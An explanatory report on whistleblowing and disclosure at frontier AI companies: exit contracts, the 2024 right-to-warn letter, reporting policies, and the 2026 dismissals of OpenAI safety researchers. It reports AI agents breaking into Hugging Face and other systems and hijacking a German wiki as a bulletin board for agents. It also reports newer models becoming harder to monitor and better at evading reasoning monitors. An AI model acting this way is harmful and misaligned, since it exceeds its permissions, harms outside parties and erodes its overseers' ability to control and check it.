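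The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains that this rule bars companies from impeding communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. The SEC can act even if a company has already changed its contracts. In 2015 it penalised KBR, an engineering company, even though KBR had agreed to fix its wording. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over confidentiality terms for its clients.

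The whistleblowers said OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret and give up the money that Congress meant whistleblowers to receive.

The leaked release gives the complaint mixed support. One paragraph says that nothing in the contract stops an employee from giving information to any state or federal agency, which undercuts the first two accusations, at least for this version. The fourth has more support, because in the same paragraph the employee waives any money they might recover if an agency pursues claims on their behalf. Another paragraph limits the waiver to money from OpenAI, so it is unclear whether the contract affected SEC awards, which the SEC itself pays. Those awards matter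 a great deal to people considering reporting. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, by Bullock and Arnold's count. The complaint also covered other agreements, including those staff signed when they joined, and their wording may have been worse.

Even a complete victory would have had a limited effect on safety warnings. The SEC rule protects people who tell the SEC about possible securities violations, such as misleading investors, but it does not give anyone a right to warn the public that an AI model is dangerous.

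### What Congress asked

Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July, asking him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They also wanted OpenAI to remove any other terms, such as exclusion from tender offers, that it could use against staff who raised concerns in public.

Kwon replied on 31 July that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, according to a syndicated report on NDTV. The next day Grassley (2024) asked for copies of the revised contracts. He also asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced.

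A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked which would prevail if OpenAI's employee handbook conflicted with a contract that an employee had signed (Warren and Trahan, 2024). OpenAI had told the senators that the handbook now allowed reports to any government agency. The question matters because a company can usually rewrite its handbook whenever it likes.

According to AIWI, the SEC had announced no action on the complaint by mid-2026. The SEC often keeps investigations private, so it may have investigated, but two years without an announced penalty gave other companies little reason to worry. Congress had not settled the matter either. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman again about whistleblowers in late October 2026.

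### What other AI companies did

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, also had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. After these became public in July 2024, Sam McCandlish, one of the founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June, about two weeks after Piper's first article. He said that anyone who had signed the terms was free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce them. AIWI's account mentions no threat to vested equity at Anthropic. If there was none, Anthropic's terms were much milder than OpenAI's. But both companies explained themselves publicly only after outsiders raised the subject.

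Google DeepMind could not have copied OpenAI's method so easily. Its parent company's shares trade on the stock market, so employees who have received them don't need the company to arrange a sale. Google could still ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement in return for severance pay.

Less is known about the rest of the industry. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on whether they have made clear that such agreements cannot block safety whistleblowing. In its January 2026 index, Anthropic scored ten out of ten for saying so explicitly, while OpenAI and Google scored seven. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all scored zero. These companies had published no such assurance, so they may or may not use restrictive agreements.

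OpenAI was at that point the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The policy prohibits retaliation and recognises the right to report to government agencies, but AIWI warns that its protections may be voluntary rather than legally binding. Bullock and Arnold make a similar point about OpenAI's promises of May 2024. OpenAI gave up its own terms, but the law still allowed any other AI company to propose similar ones to its staff.

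## What did the 2024 letter on a right to warn ask for, and what had its signers seen?

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI gave way over its exit terms, thirteen insiders published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked every advanced AI company to make the same concession and to go much further. Eleven of the signers worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, as did two former ones.

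The four signers who knew what OpenAI was doing when the letter came out were anonymous, so readers could not question them. Three of the named signers, Saunders, Kokotajlo and Wainwright, had recent knowledge because they had left in the first half of 2024. Ziegler, who organised the letter with Kokotajlo, had left in 2021, according to AIWI, before the company released ChatGPT. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter. They could vouch for the general worry about advanced AI, but not for what happened inside OpenAI.

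### Four requests

The signers argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how serious the risks are. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervised them properly, current and former staff were among the few people who could hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stopped staff from complaining to anyone except the company that might be causing the problem.

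The letter asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or withhold vested equity to punish such criticism. They would give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

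The last principle went furthest because it would have protected some leaks. The signers accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process if one existed. If none existed, they wanted staff to remain free to go public. They did not define "adequate" or propose who should decide, and an employee about to publish would probably disagree with the employer about it.

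### Dangers that break no law

The signers wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold agree. They consider California's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, but it covers only reports of lawbreaking. Unlike nuclear power workers, OpenAI's staff had few written safety rules to point to in 2024, so they could see a serious danger without being able to name a law their employer was breaking.

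The law can also take years to catch up with a new technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music-sharing service that started in 1999. By the time judges had ruled on it, other services had appeared with slightly different technology. Lower courts found those legal until the Supreme Court overruled them in 2005. An employee who reported such a service in 2003 could not have known whether it was breaking the law.

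US law already protects federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, and railway workers who report hazardous conditions, even if no law was broken. But a similar rule for AI companies might not have covered the signers' main fears. Bullock and Arnold expect it to exclude highly speculative future harms and any report to the media. They still favour a limit of this kind, because a looser law could let disgruntled staff give technical secrets to competitors.

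Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented the group without charge, compared a right to warn to the fire alarms in a school. The comparison works better for an employee who has seen a failed test than for one who expects trouble in several years.

### What insiders had seen at OpenAI

On the day of the letter, Kokotajlo described a specific case to *The New York Times*. In 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft ran the tests without approval from a safety board that the two companies shared. Microsoft denied this, but later admitted that some of the tests had used an early version of the model before the board reviewed it. Microsoft's admission is better evidence than Kokotajlo's account,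 which was secondhand.

He also told the newspaper that he saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2027, and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Forecasting had been part of his job, but he could not have proved these figures even by publishing every document he had seen.

Other insiders described pressure on safety work. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. In July, OpenAI told senators that it was devoting 20% of its computing power to safety. Both statements could be true if the 20% included computing power that other teams used.

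That same month *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its new model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a May launch date. Some staff were invited to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The newspaper's sources had experienced these events themselves, and OpenAI mainly disputed how to interpret them.

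### The breach that OpenAI kept to itself

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

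Hundreds of employees therefore knew about the breach, but it stayed out of the press for more than a year, until *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024 based on two anonymous sources. The leak was fairly harmless, because by then the details were of little use to another hacker. The public also learned from it that OpenAI had decided on its own that a theft of its technical secrets was no threat to national security.

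Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on Leike's team, feared that a foreign state's spies could steal the weights of OpenAI's models or the key ideas behind them. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient". *Whistleblowing as a Shield* (El Touny, 2026) also quotes this phrase. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, Aschenbrenner said that he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few managers, then sent it to members of the board after a major security incident some weeks later. He said that the company's leaders were unhappy about that and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

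OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking. By his account, the alleged leak was a document on future safety measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He said such sharing was normal at the company, and that OpenAI told him it fired him rather than warning him again because of the security memo. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the 2023 breach and told the board about it before he joined.

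The two accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. The incident that made Aschenbrenner go to the board happened while he worked at OpenAI, so it cannot be the early 2023 breach if OpenAI is right about the date. He may have meant a different incident that is still secret. Neither side has published the memo or the dismissal papers, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fired him because of the memo. Even if it did, he might have had no legal remedy, since weak security is not necessarily illegal.

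On the day the letter came out, Aschenbrenner published a 165-page paper predicting how AI would advance from GPT-4 to systems far beyond human ability. The paper was mostly a forecast based largely on public trends, while his complaint about security concerned things he had seen at work.

### What Saunders and Toner told the Senate

Saunders supported part of Aschenbrenner's complaint when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This is the most serious first-hand claim that any of the letter's signers has made. Saunders described theft by staff, while Aschenbrenner had worried mainly about foreign states, but a spy could have exploited the same weaknesses by recruiting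 or impersonating one engineer.

Saunders also told the senators that OpenAI's newest model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had published that finding a few days earlier, so it was not inside knowledge. He said human-level AI might arrive in as little as three years, and he feared that OpenAI would miss dangerous abilities in later models. Both were forecasts, but he based the second on having seen the company put release dates ahead of careful testing.

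Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when she and other directors briefly removed Sam Altman. She testified that the leading companies were entirely serious about building human-level AI, and that many people inside them thought they might succeed within ten or twenty years, while some thought it could take only one to three. Toner was well placed to know what people in the industry believed, but her testimony could not show that they were right.

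Toner had made more pointed claims in a podcast interview that May. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm's review had found that the board did not remove Altman over concerns about product safety. That finding was about the directors' motives, so it did not address Toner's claim that Altman had misinformed them.

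Both witnesses also talked about how hard it is to report concerns. Saunders wanted a list of government contacts who would understand a technical concern and could act on it. He also wanted protection for people who report dangers that break no law. Toner said vague laws discourage people whose complaints don't fit categories written for older industries. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company fired her in 2021, asked for clear instructions on what non-disclosure agreements allow.

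### A letter with few details

Reporters noticed at once how little the letter disclosed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, predicted that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. It found only one specific complaint, about the Bing tests. It objected that people who sign such letters do not connect their fears to particular products or decisions, or explain what safe development would look like. Sceptics, it said, would see another prediction of disaster without compelling evidence.

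The article itself gave the signers' likely reply, that they had promised not to reveal the details. Kokotajlo, for one, was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI. The signers could hardly reveal those details in a letter that asked for permission to speak.

Confidentiality explains only part of the letter's vagueness. Kokotajlo described the Bing tests to a reporter, and three months later Saunders described security weaknesses to the Senate. Neither faced any known penalty. The signers could probably have included a few such episodes in the letter. They had a reason to leave them out, since a letter about one company's failings would have been a poor basis for asking the whole industry to adopt common principles. But without such examples, readers who doubted that AI was dangerous had little reason to change their minds.

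*Platformer* also found the safety debate tedious because the harms from chatbots had so far been more funny than terrifying. That objection has not lasted, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers two years later.

### How the companies answered

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and would keep talking to governments and other groups. Its spokeswoman pointed to the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline opened in April 2024, and to a board safety committee formed about a week earlier. Ziegler told CNN that it was hard for outsiders to judge how seriously the company took its promises. Google did not respond to reporters. Nanda kept his job and still leads a research team at Google DeepMind.

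No company adopted all four principles. OpenAI had already given up most of its non-disparagement agreements, and in October 2024 it became the first frontier AI company to publish its internal reporting policy. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) told staff to take concerns to a manager, the personnel department, the legal team or the hotline.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing without pressure from a scandal or a regulator, but the timing suggests some pressure. California's SB-53, which requires large AI developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, took effect two weeks later.

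The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It scored their policies out of ten on 29 points, such as reporting channels, protection from retaliation and the handling of investigations.

| Company | What the public could read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its own safety rules | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 |
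| OpenAI | Full reporting policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | General statement that staff have protections | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Code of ethics | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Statement that a policy exists | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | Nothing | 0.0 |

These scores partly measure openness, because a company got zero on any point for which the institute found no information. Google scored higher than OpenAI without publishing a policy, since the institute also counted what companies told it in a survey. Staff may be able to read a fuller policy than the public can. The scores also don't measure how a company behaves. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the institute's reviewers said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

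### What the policies promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which replaced the first version on 12 January, prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. It covers AI safety concerns, including weak safeguards, gaps in testing and new risks from a model's abilities, even when no rule has been broken. Staff can report to any government agency or to Congress without telling the company first. As written, the policy fills part of the legal gap the signers complained about.

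However, OpenAI's policy treats safety concerns less rigorously than misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two working days and give an update within thirty, but the policy sets no such deadlines for a safety concern. The compliance team reviews the concern with experts and may pass it to senior managers or the board's safety committee, but it may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation. That is partly reasonable, since a dispute about how much testing is enough may not involve any wrongdoing. But an employee who thinks senior managers are taking too much risk could find that the review only confirms that those managers made the decision.

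OpenAI did not adopt the letter's request about leaks. Its policy lists unauthorised disclosure to outsiders, including the media, as misconduct that colleagues should report, and provides no way to take concerns to an independent expert organisation. Only the policy's appendix for the European Union comes close to what the signers wanted. There, OpenAI acknowledges that EU law may protect someone who goes public after official reports have failed, or who reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. Those protections depend on where the employee works and mainly concern suspected breaches of EU law.

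AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged the new version the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. The policy still had no appeals process and did not explain how independent the compliance team was from the company's lawyers and executives. It also did not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates that California's law requires during an investigation.

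Anthropic's policy raises a similar question of independence. Staff can report anonymously through an outside firm's software, but the report goes to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Complaints about the officer go to Anthropic's president. Anthropic did promise to monitor how well the policy works, which AIWI says no other frontier AI company had done.

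A company can also interpret its own policy when a dispute arises. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Karl Koch argues that companies in a voluntary system share only what they want to. Koch leads AIWI and campaigns for stronger laws, but his point holds for any promise that an employee cannot enforce in court.

### Why staff may still keep quiet

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons why employees might hold back even when an independent reviewer asks them directly. They may fear punishment from managers or colleagues, think that speaking up will change nothing, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. A shared financial interest can also keep a group silent. The paper cites a study in which people became more willing to act dishonestly together when they shared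 a reward. AI staff who own equity share such a reward, because a delayed release could lower the value of everyone's stake.

This research comes from other industries, so it shows only that AI companies have the conditions in which people elsewhere have kept quiet. But some of it also shows that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not mentioned to senior management.

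AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people with complaints may have been more willing to take part. The answers show that some insiders distrust the official channels, but not how common this is.

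Their caution has some basis. AIWI cites figures that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported inside their company. This makes internal reporting look riskier than it is, because most people report internally first. In 2021, three-quarters of those who won SEC awards had done so. But people who report only internally may have less protection. The Supreme Court has ruled that the main US law on securities whistleblowers protects them from retaliation only if they also report to the SEC.

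*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even a disputed dismissal like this can frighten staff, because her former colleagues cannot tell who is right and some may decide it is safer not to object.

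Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow people to tell a reviewer. They also suggest paying staff bonuses for following the company's safety rules, to offset the money everyone stands to make from a fast release. Some obstacles would be cheaper to remove. For example, one former insider told AIWI that the company automatically notified managers when an employee took its training on reporting concerns.

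## Who made the AI incidents of 2026 public, and why did OpenAI dismiss three researchers?

Outsiders uncovered most of the AI incidents made public in the summer and autumn of 2026. Hugging Face, the hub where developers share AI models, was the first of them to speak publicly. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had got into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff had detected the break-in earlier that week, and autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but staff found no tampering with the models the public uses.

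Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were or which AI model they ran on. It reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI had not come forward when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the story on 20 July, but it did so the next day. On 29 July, OpenAI added that the agents had also broken into other services, according to Moon's *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* (2026).

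OpenAI's five-day delay was short if it spent that time establishing that the agents were its own. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it with outside specialists, so OpenAI might not have been able to hide its part for long. Its admission is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an incident that nobody else had noticed.

### A German website and what came after

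A case in Germany is a better test because the victim raised no alarm. In May 2026, OpenAI agents began editing DseWiki, a German programming wiki that anyone could edit. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported that they turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the agents made more than 15,000 edits in May and June, and that nobody detected the edits until late August.

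Outside researchers published the case on 4 September, about four months after it began. Reuters also cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, so insiders may have helped confirm it. OpenAI then said it was investigating, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*. The Jerusalem Post credited the company with the revelation in its headline, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*, but noted in its summary that OpenAI had at first not reported the case.

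It is less clear how long OpenAI had known. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reported that the case stayed secret for weeks, and Koch and two co-authors accuse OpenAI of keeping it quiet for that long. If nobody had spotted the edits before late August, OpenAI had little time to hide anything. An employee could have leaked the incident only if the company knew about it.

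On 23 September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's agents had been involved in another incident, at a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Two days later, it reported that they had also reached websites of US government agencies. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI about other incidents, and Koch and his co-authors quote a complaint that the company was "refusing to tell" them. Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked.

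Anthropic had such incidents too. It reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Incident | How it became public | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | The victim announced it; OpenAI came forward on 21 July | 16 July | Days after detection |
| Other services in the same episode | OpenAI announced it | 29 July | About two weeks after the victim's announcement |
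| German programming wiki | Outside researchers published it; Reuters had two unnamed sources | 4 September | About four months after the first edits |
| Claude models in three companies' systems | Anthropic reported it | By mid-September | Unclear |
| Australian Medicare website | *The New York Times* reported it | 23 September | Unclear |
| US government websites | *The New York Times* reported it | 25 September | Unclear |

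No employee is known to have been the first to reveal any of these incidents, partly because agents that break into other people's systems leave traces that the owners or outside researchers can find. Other dangers stay inside the company, as OpenAI's 2023 security breach did for more than a year, and the public depends on the company or an employee to disclose them.

### What the companies had to report

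US law required very little of this disclosure. No federal law generally requires AI developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Laws that apply to companies in general can still cover part of an incident. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All fifty states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information.

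These rules mostly apply to the company that suffers a break-in. In July that was Hugging Face, which promised to contact any customers whose data the intruder had reached. A company whose agents break in elsewhere may have nothing to report under a data breach law, because its own records are intact.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards. Prosecutors could also argue that a company had recklessly allowed its AI system to commit a crime. These legal routes could punish a company afterwards, but they set no deadline for telling the public what happened.

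California's SB-53 goes further by requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess the risk that a model might escape human control. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the July incident qualifies. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may learn nothing about an incident even if the company complies fully.

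The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI may have done this in the German case, but the evidence is thin. It consists of a social media post saying so, which lamplighter (2026) shared in *OpenAI Agents Hijacked German Website*, a thread on a news forum.

Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company may have no clear duty to tell the public about alarming AI behaviour it sees in its own tests if no data leaks and no customer or investor is harmed.

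### Three dismissals

On 12 September Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. At the end of the month Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce them in court. About two days after Brockman signed, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

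Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang managed programmes on the safety team. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

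OpenAI's official explanation was vaguer. It first said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust that its work depends on. On 9 October it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

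The researchers said OpenAI gave them different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, but by his account OpenAI told him it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR. He said OpenAI gave this reason only orally.

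Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been trying to get AI companies to agree on limits that would keep their models' reasoning readable. Many AI models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer or act, and people or other programs can check this text for signs of trouble. Researchers call a model "monitorable" if the text reliably shows what the model is doing. Balesni said he worked on the proposed limits with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

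OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they didn't. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. No public account of her case involves outsiders.

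### The joint letter

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that their dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to stop making its models harder to monitor, to set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors.

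In the letter, the three researchers also responded to rumours. On 1 September the news site The Information had published a leak about a technique behind OpenAI's new model, Astra, that supposedly made the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The three denied being the source and wrote that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumour that someone had shared a board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them. They denied telling the press about their dismissals.

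Whoever leaked to The Information was right that monitoring was getting harder, a kind of danger that a hacked website would not have revealed. OpenAI conceded in its paper on GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor, and Korbak had worked on finding out why. OpenAI reported in its November system card for the next version, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted, that the new model was even better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

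In their letter, Korbak and colleagues gave a qualified denial that they had acted without permission. They wrote that internal policies were "being developed in real time" during the investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time. They did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. OpenAI called its policies clear. Both descriptions could be partly true if OpenAI had a firm general rule on sensitive information but had not worked out how it applied to an evaluator it had invited in itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner had also defended his conduct as normal practice when OpenAI fired him in 2024.

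Nobody outside OpenAI can check its accusation, because the company has kept its evidence private. The public does not know which documents or messages OpenAI objected to, who received them, which rules they broke or whether METR got anything it should not have seen. OpenAI might have fair reasons for keeping this private, since employers rarely publish personnel files and describing exactly what the three had disclosed could spread it further. It announced one finding about all three, though it had apparently given them different reasons for their dismissals. Wang's admitted mistake looks too small to justify dismissal by itself, but OpenAI says there was more.

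The researchers' broader claim, in Balesni's words, was that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its "near-term interests". Nothing they have published proves this. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but METR released its report in late August, a month before the dismissals, and OpenAI did not stop it. The company had also tolerated much open disagreement. The letter mentions a petition, Pacing the Frontier, which 394 OpenAI employees signed and which popularised "pacing", a term Wang had coined. OpenAI may have accepted public criticism but not private contacts it did not control.

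Those contacts had little protection under OpenAI's rules. Its policy on raising concerns lets staff report to any government agency or to Congress without asking first. METR is neither, so an employee talking to METR has to rely on the company's permission. Korbak thought he had permission because OpenAI had given him the job.

### The executive dismissed in January

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in January over the senior safety executive it dismissed after she objected to a product launch. *The Wall Street Journal* identified the product as "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT feature. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denies.

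She was dismissed within a few weeks of objecting, which is a reason for suspicion but does not prove retaliation. A person can object to a product and also have treated a colleague badly, and an employer can use a real complaint as an excuse to remove a critic. Outsiders cannot tell these possibilities apart without the complaint, the findings of any investigation and a record of who made the decision. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody could prove that this was retaliation.

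Some of the strongest commentary on both cases comes from people who run support groups for whistleblowers. Karl Koch of AIWI co-wrote the article on the January case and the October *Fortune* article that accuses OpenAI of policing its safety staff instead of itself. Koch and his *Fortune* co-authors say they have worked inside a frontier AI company and help insiders to speak out. They probably hear of cases that never reach the press, but they hear from the people complaining, not from employers, and their organisations exist to argue for stronger protection. Their summary that OpenAI fired people for sharing information with evaluators fits Korbak's and Balesni's accounts but not Wang's.

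### Evaluators inside the companies

The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to drop METR, but it has not done so. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study or test AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) explains that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an evaluator to delay publication.

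Anthropic had announced its own arrangement on 15 October, giving six METR staff access similar to that of employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

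METR is less independent than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. Bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot refuse to let them in, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. If a company ended such an agreement after a critical report, people would notice, which gives the evaluator some leverage. But an evaluator that depends on continued access also has a reason to avoid a public quarrel.

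### Can evaluators replace leaks?

These arrangements reduce the need for some leaks. The people who signed the 2024 letter on a right to warn could tell the public that they were worried, but could not show why. An evaluator with access to a company's models and records can check such a worry and lawfully publish the evidence. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident gave the public a detailed outside account within about six weeks of the victim's announcement. Employees can also talk to a competent person who does not report to their manager.

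This works only if employees dare to talk. Two of the three dismissed researchers say that OpenAI objected to their contacts with outside organisations, and their former colleagues cannot know whether that is true. An employee deciding how frank to be with an evaluator will probably assume that it is. OpenAI could easily fix much of this by publishing what staff may tell each evaluator and promising not to punish them for it, which is close to what the letter asked for.

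The effect of redactions also depends on what counts as confidential. OpenAI's 2024 exit contract defined confidential information broadly enough to include staffing and policies. If the company used a similar definition for redactions, it could remove the most embarrassing parts of a report and still comply with the agreement. A narrow definition covering only technical secrets and security weaknesses would do much less damage. Delay can matter as much as redaction, because a warning about a new model is less useful after millions of people have started using it. OpenAI can only request a delay, so an evaluator could presumably refuse, though that would strain the relationship.

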